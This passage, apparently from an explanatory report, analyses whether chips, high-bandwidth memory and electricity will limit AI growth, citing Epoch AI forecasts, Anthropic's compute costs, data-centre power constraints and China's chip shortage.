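Remote computing suits a household or factory robot, which is usually near a good network and can stop safely if it loses the signal. A drone moving at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres during a 200-millisecond delay, so it needs to avoid obstacles by itself. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that some drones trail an optical fibre back to their operators. A rover on Mars waits 6 to 44 minutes for a reply from Earth, so it needs an onboard computer for urgent decisions.

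## Will chips, memory or electricity run short in the next few years?

A robot that relies on a data centre shares chips and electricity with chatbots, coding agents and every other use of AI. The world can add only so many chips and power plants each year, so inefficient machines also limit how much AI can run in total.

### What one gigawatt can run

The number of AI workers that a given electricity supply can run is

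workers = power available ÷ power per worker

where a worker is one copy of a model doing one job at a time. If each needs one kilowatt, including cooling, a gigawatt (10⁹ watts) runs one million. If each needed only a brain's 20 watts, the same gigawatt would run 50 million. One kilowatt is just a round number, and the machines described earlier give very different results.

| Power per worker | Basis | Workers per gigawatt |
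|---|---|---|
| 20 watts | a brain | 50 million |
| 150 watts | one agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | 6.7 million |
| 1 kilowatt | round number | 1 million |
| 2.7 kilowatts | one of 500 copies sharing six racks | 370,000 |
| 1,400 kilowatts | one mind alone on six racks | 700 |

The 150-watt figure is probably too low, for the reasons given earlier. The last row is for workers that keep learning and so cannot share their weights.

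Whether a gigawatt is a lot depends on how many AI workers people want. There are about 30 million software engineers, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). One AI worker for each would take 30 gigawatts at one kilowatt per worker, or 0.6 gigawatts at 20 watts. In January 2026 all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At one kilowatt each, one AI worker for each of the world's 8.1 billion people would take 8,100 gigawatts, about 40% of all the energy people use in all forms.

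Sharma concludes from similar arithmetic that physical capacity is not the limit. Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their electricity use to roughly double by 2030, to an average of about 110 gigawatts. People could give computing a much larger share of the world's energy. But a data centre needs that energy as electricity, in a particular place and by a certain date, and it also needs chips.

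### A forecast from 2024

The computing used to train leading AI models had been growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* in 2024. At that rate, a single training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The paper estimates the largest run that each of several limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
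|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps of the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible and would need about 6 gigawatts. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

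Construction has kept up with this forecast so far. The study projected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter* described a site at the low end of that range in 2025. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the record would go from one gigawatt to five in about two years.

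The record for computing power at a single site has doubled even faster, every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. In August 2024 Epoch AI put the record at the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2 could now do about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 300 days if it ran at 20% of its peak speed, which Dan Fu considers common in training. That is a twenty-fifth of the forecast. If the record keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a single site would reach the forecast in a little under three years, in 2029.

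In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI still thought growth would probably continue to 2030.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

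Other suppliers are growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are also faster, the total computing power shipped doubled.

The 2024 study projected that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. If chips have become about 36% faster each year, in line with the long-term trend, then 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power means about 80% more chips each year, which is near the top of that range.

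In 2024 the main bottleneck in production was advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its stacks of HBM. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a year later, and then by 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000 a month. New packaging plants take time to set up because they need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

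Processors were less of a problem. Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation. If AI companies outbid phone makers for the rest, production of AI chips could grow a great deal before TSMC needed new factories. Total output of the most advanced wafers would grow much more slowly, by an estimated 5% to 20% a year, so AI companies would eventually run out of capacity to take from other buyers.

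### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the other bottleneck in 2024, when manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. One analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year until 2028, while SK Hynix, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year. Much of the early growth in production came from converting factories that had made ordinary DRAM. This is quicker than building new factories, but it leaves less memory for phones, PCs and servers, so a shortage of HBM can raise the price of both kinds of memory.

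One way a lack of memory limits AI is by capping the number of separate minds that the hardware can hold. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of its Blackwell chips, with a total of roughly 800,000 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. That would hold the synapses of only 13,500 brains at the low estimate of 59 terabytes each, or eight million minds at Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes each.

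The other is how fast present models can work. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second those Blackwell racks could generate with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and adjusted its calculation to fit real tests. If each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, the racks could generate 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens, as in a long coding session, they could generate only 500 million, because they have to read more stored data for each new token.

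By the same estimate, memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for arithmetic. Memory therefore looks less likely than electricity to become the main limit in the United States, though in China memory is already the main limit.

### Electricity

A data centre can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, but the grid takes longer to expand. The times below, except the data centre figure, come from Epoch AI's 2024 study and apply to the United States.

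| Project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Data centre | under 2 years |
| Gas or solar power plant | under 2 years |
| Delivery of large transformers | up to 2 years |
| Wait to connect a new power plant to the grid | 5 years on average |
| Power station of more than 3 gigawatts | about 5 years |
| Long-distance transmission line | about 10 years |

Money is not the main obstacle to getting electricity, because power costs much less than the chips that use it. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. If the chips last four years, each year they sit idle without a grid connection wastes about $4,250 per kilowatt. Electricity for that year would cost about $760 at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres typically paid. An owner would therefore be willing to pay double for power that arrives a year sooner.

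Companies generate electricity on site to avoid the queue for the grid. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the owners of Colossus 2 installed 19 gas turbines there in two months, and it treats access to power as a bigger problem than Nvidia's output of chips. On-site gas generation still needs turbines, pipelines and permits.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts of electricity by 2028, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. That is nearly five times what all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. The shortfall is the difference between what companies want to build and what the grid can serve, so it depends partly on whether their plans are realistic.

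### Demand, prices and money

By early 2026, some people expected demand for AI to outgrow supply. Alderson, in *The coming AI compute crunch*, thought coding agents would cause a shortage because each programmer who adopts them uses so many tokens. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could generate was growing 3.4-fold.

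Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, while supply was about 6 billion for requests of medium length. At those growth rates, demand would overtake supply after a few months on the high estimate, or after about three years on the low one. Supply has since grown faster than computing power alone would suggest. In November Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold growth is still less than half of the estimated growth in demand.

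AI companies were already rationing computing power in the spring. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch shows how a shortage of computing can raise a company's costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. The loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). Anthropic said customers consistently wanted more computing than it had, and it blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion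 of short-term capacity, which cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

Anthropic normally books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A company that underestimates demand therefore has to rent short-term capacity at high prices until new capacity arrives. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term capacity soon.

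According to the same filing, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, half of it before December 2030. About $70 billion is due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

Financing could still become a problem. Epoch AI found in June that five of the largest builders of data centres, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, were about to spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses bring in, so they would need to borrow or use savings. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers also depend on outside lenders, and that if those lenders pull back, contracted capacity could come late, cost more or never arrive (Shetti and Basil, *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*).

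Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that demand for AI is levelling off, as Blodget (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*. He notes that Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter but only about $5.2 billion in the third, and calculates that monthly revenue barely grew from July to September. Anthropic's spending on expensive short-term capacity is evidence against this explanation, since a company with too few customers would have no reason to rent such capacity.

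### Plenty of power, too few chips

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of electricity but weaker chips. By Heffernan's account, it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because its energy is practically free.

Huawei has shown that this works for a single system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a machine that is faster than one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks but uses four times the power. Its owners can afford the extra electricity because it costs only 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in some regions.

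ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China cannot make enough of these chips. The size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, supports this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, from satellite images of the cooling equipment and other evidence, that the site has 170 megawatts of computers, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. In November Epoch AI put that at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, though it is about 5% of the 1.5 million H100s given earlier for Colossus 2.

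Less efficient chips explain only part of this gap. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The rest comes from Colossus 2's size. At that ratio, it uses about 950 megawatts, more than five times as much as Horinger. With Nvidia's chips but no extra power, Horinger would therefore still have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

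China could power a larger site, but Huawei lacks the chips to fill it, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

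China's AI companies still depend on foreign technology. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's access to computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, including those smuggled into China or rented abroad by Chinese companies.

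### A delay or a ceiling?

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans argues that the present shortage is temporary because at least a trillion dollars of data centre spending is coming, software is becoming more efficient, and the shortage in early 2026 came almost entirely from the use of AI in software development. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, prices for the largest models would rise and most people would switch to smaller models, which would soon become as good as today's best.

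In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also doubts that computing will be a hard limit, and projects that there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems with lasting goals or personalities by the early 2030s. But 200 million of them running constantly at one kilowatt each would need 200 gigawatts, nearly twice the expected demand of all data centres in 2030. There would be enough power for that many only if most of them were small or idle for much of the day, as a virtual companion might be.

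The argument for a ceiling is that the leading companies can't keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so they could grow faster than the total. If companies with a quarter of the total quadrupled their computing every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

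Chip production cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long without enormous spending. Even with performance per dollar improving 49% a year, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year to sustain that growth. By early 2026, the AI boom had doubled the share of US economic output that goes into computing infrastructure, from 0.7% to 1.4%. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year and the economy did not grow, that share would reach about 11% by early 2030.

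Growth in computing will therefore probably slow before 2030 unless AI brings in far more revenue. But computing would still grow tenfold in two and a half years at a rate of 2.5-fold a year, or in just under six years at 1.5-fold. Better algorithms would also let the same chips do about three times as much each year, by the estimate given earlier.

China's experience suggests that even a severe shortage mainly causes delay. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the shortage alone would put Chinese models about 13 months behind, and that Chinese companies recover half of this by training on the outputs of American models. A worldwide shortage might cause a longer delay, because there would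 be no better-supplied competitor to learn from.

Prices in 2027 and early 2028 will help show whether the shortage is temporary, because the capacity that companies booked in late 2026 should have arrived by then. If the extra cost of short-term computing shrinks while use keeps growing, the shortage was temporary. If that extra cost persists and suppliers deliver late, the limit is more lasting. If prices fall and chips sit idle, that would support Blodget's view that demand has weakened.

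Sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips will show whether the slower growth in chip supply was temporary. If new data centres are full of chips but stand idle for lack of electricity, that would confirm Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that power runs short first. Empty racks in data centres that have power would mean that the United States was short of chips, as China has been.
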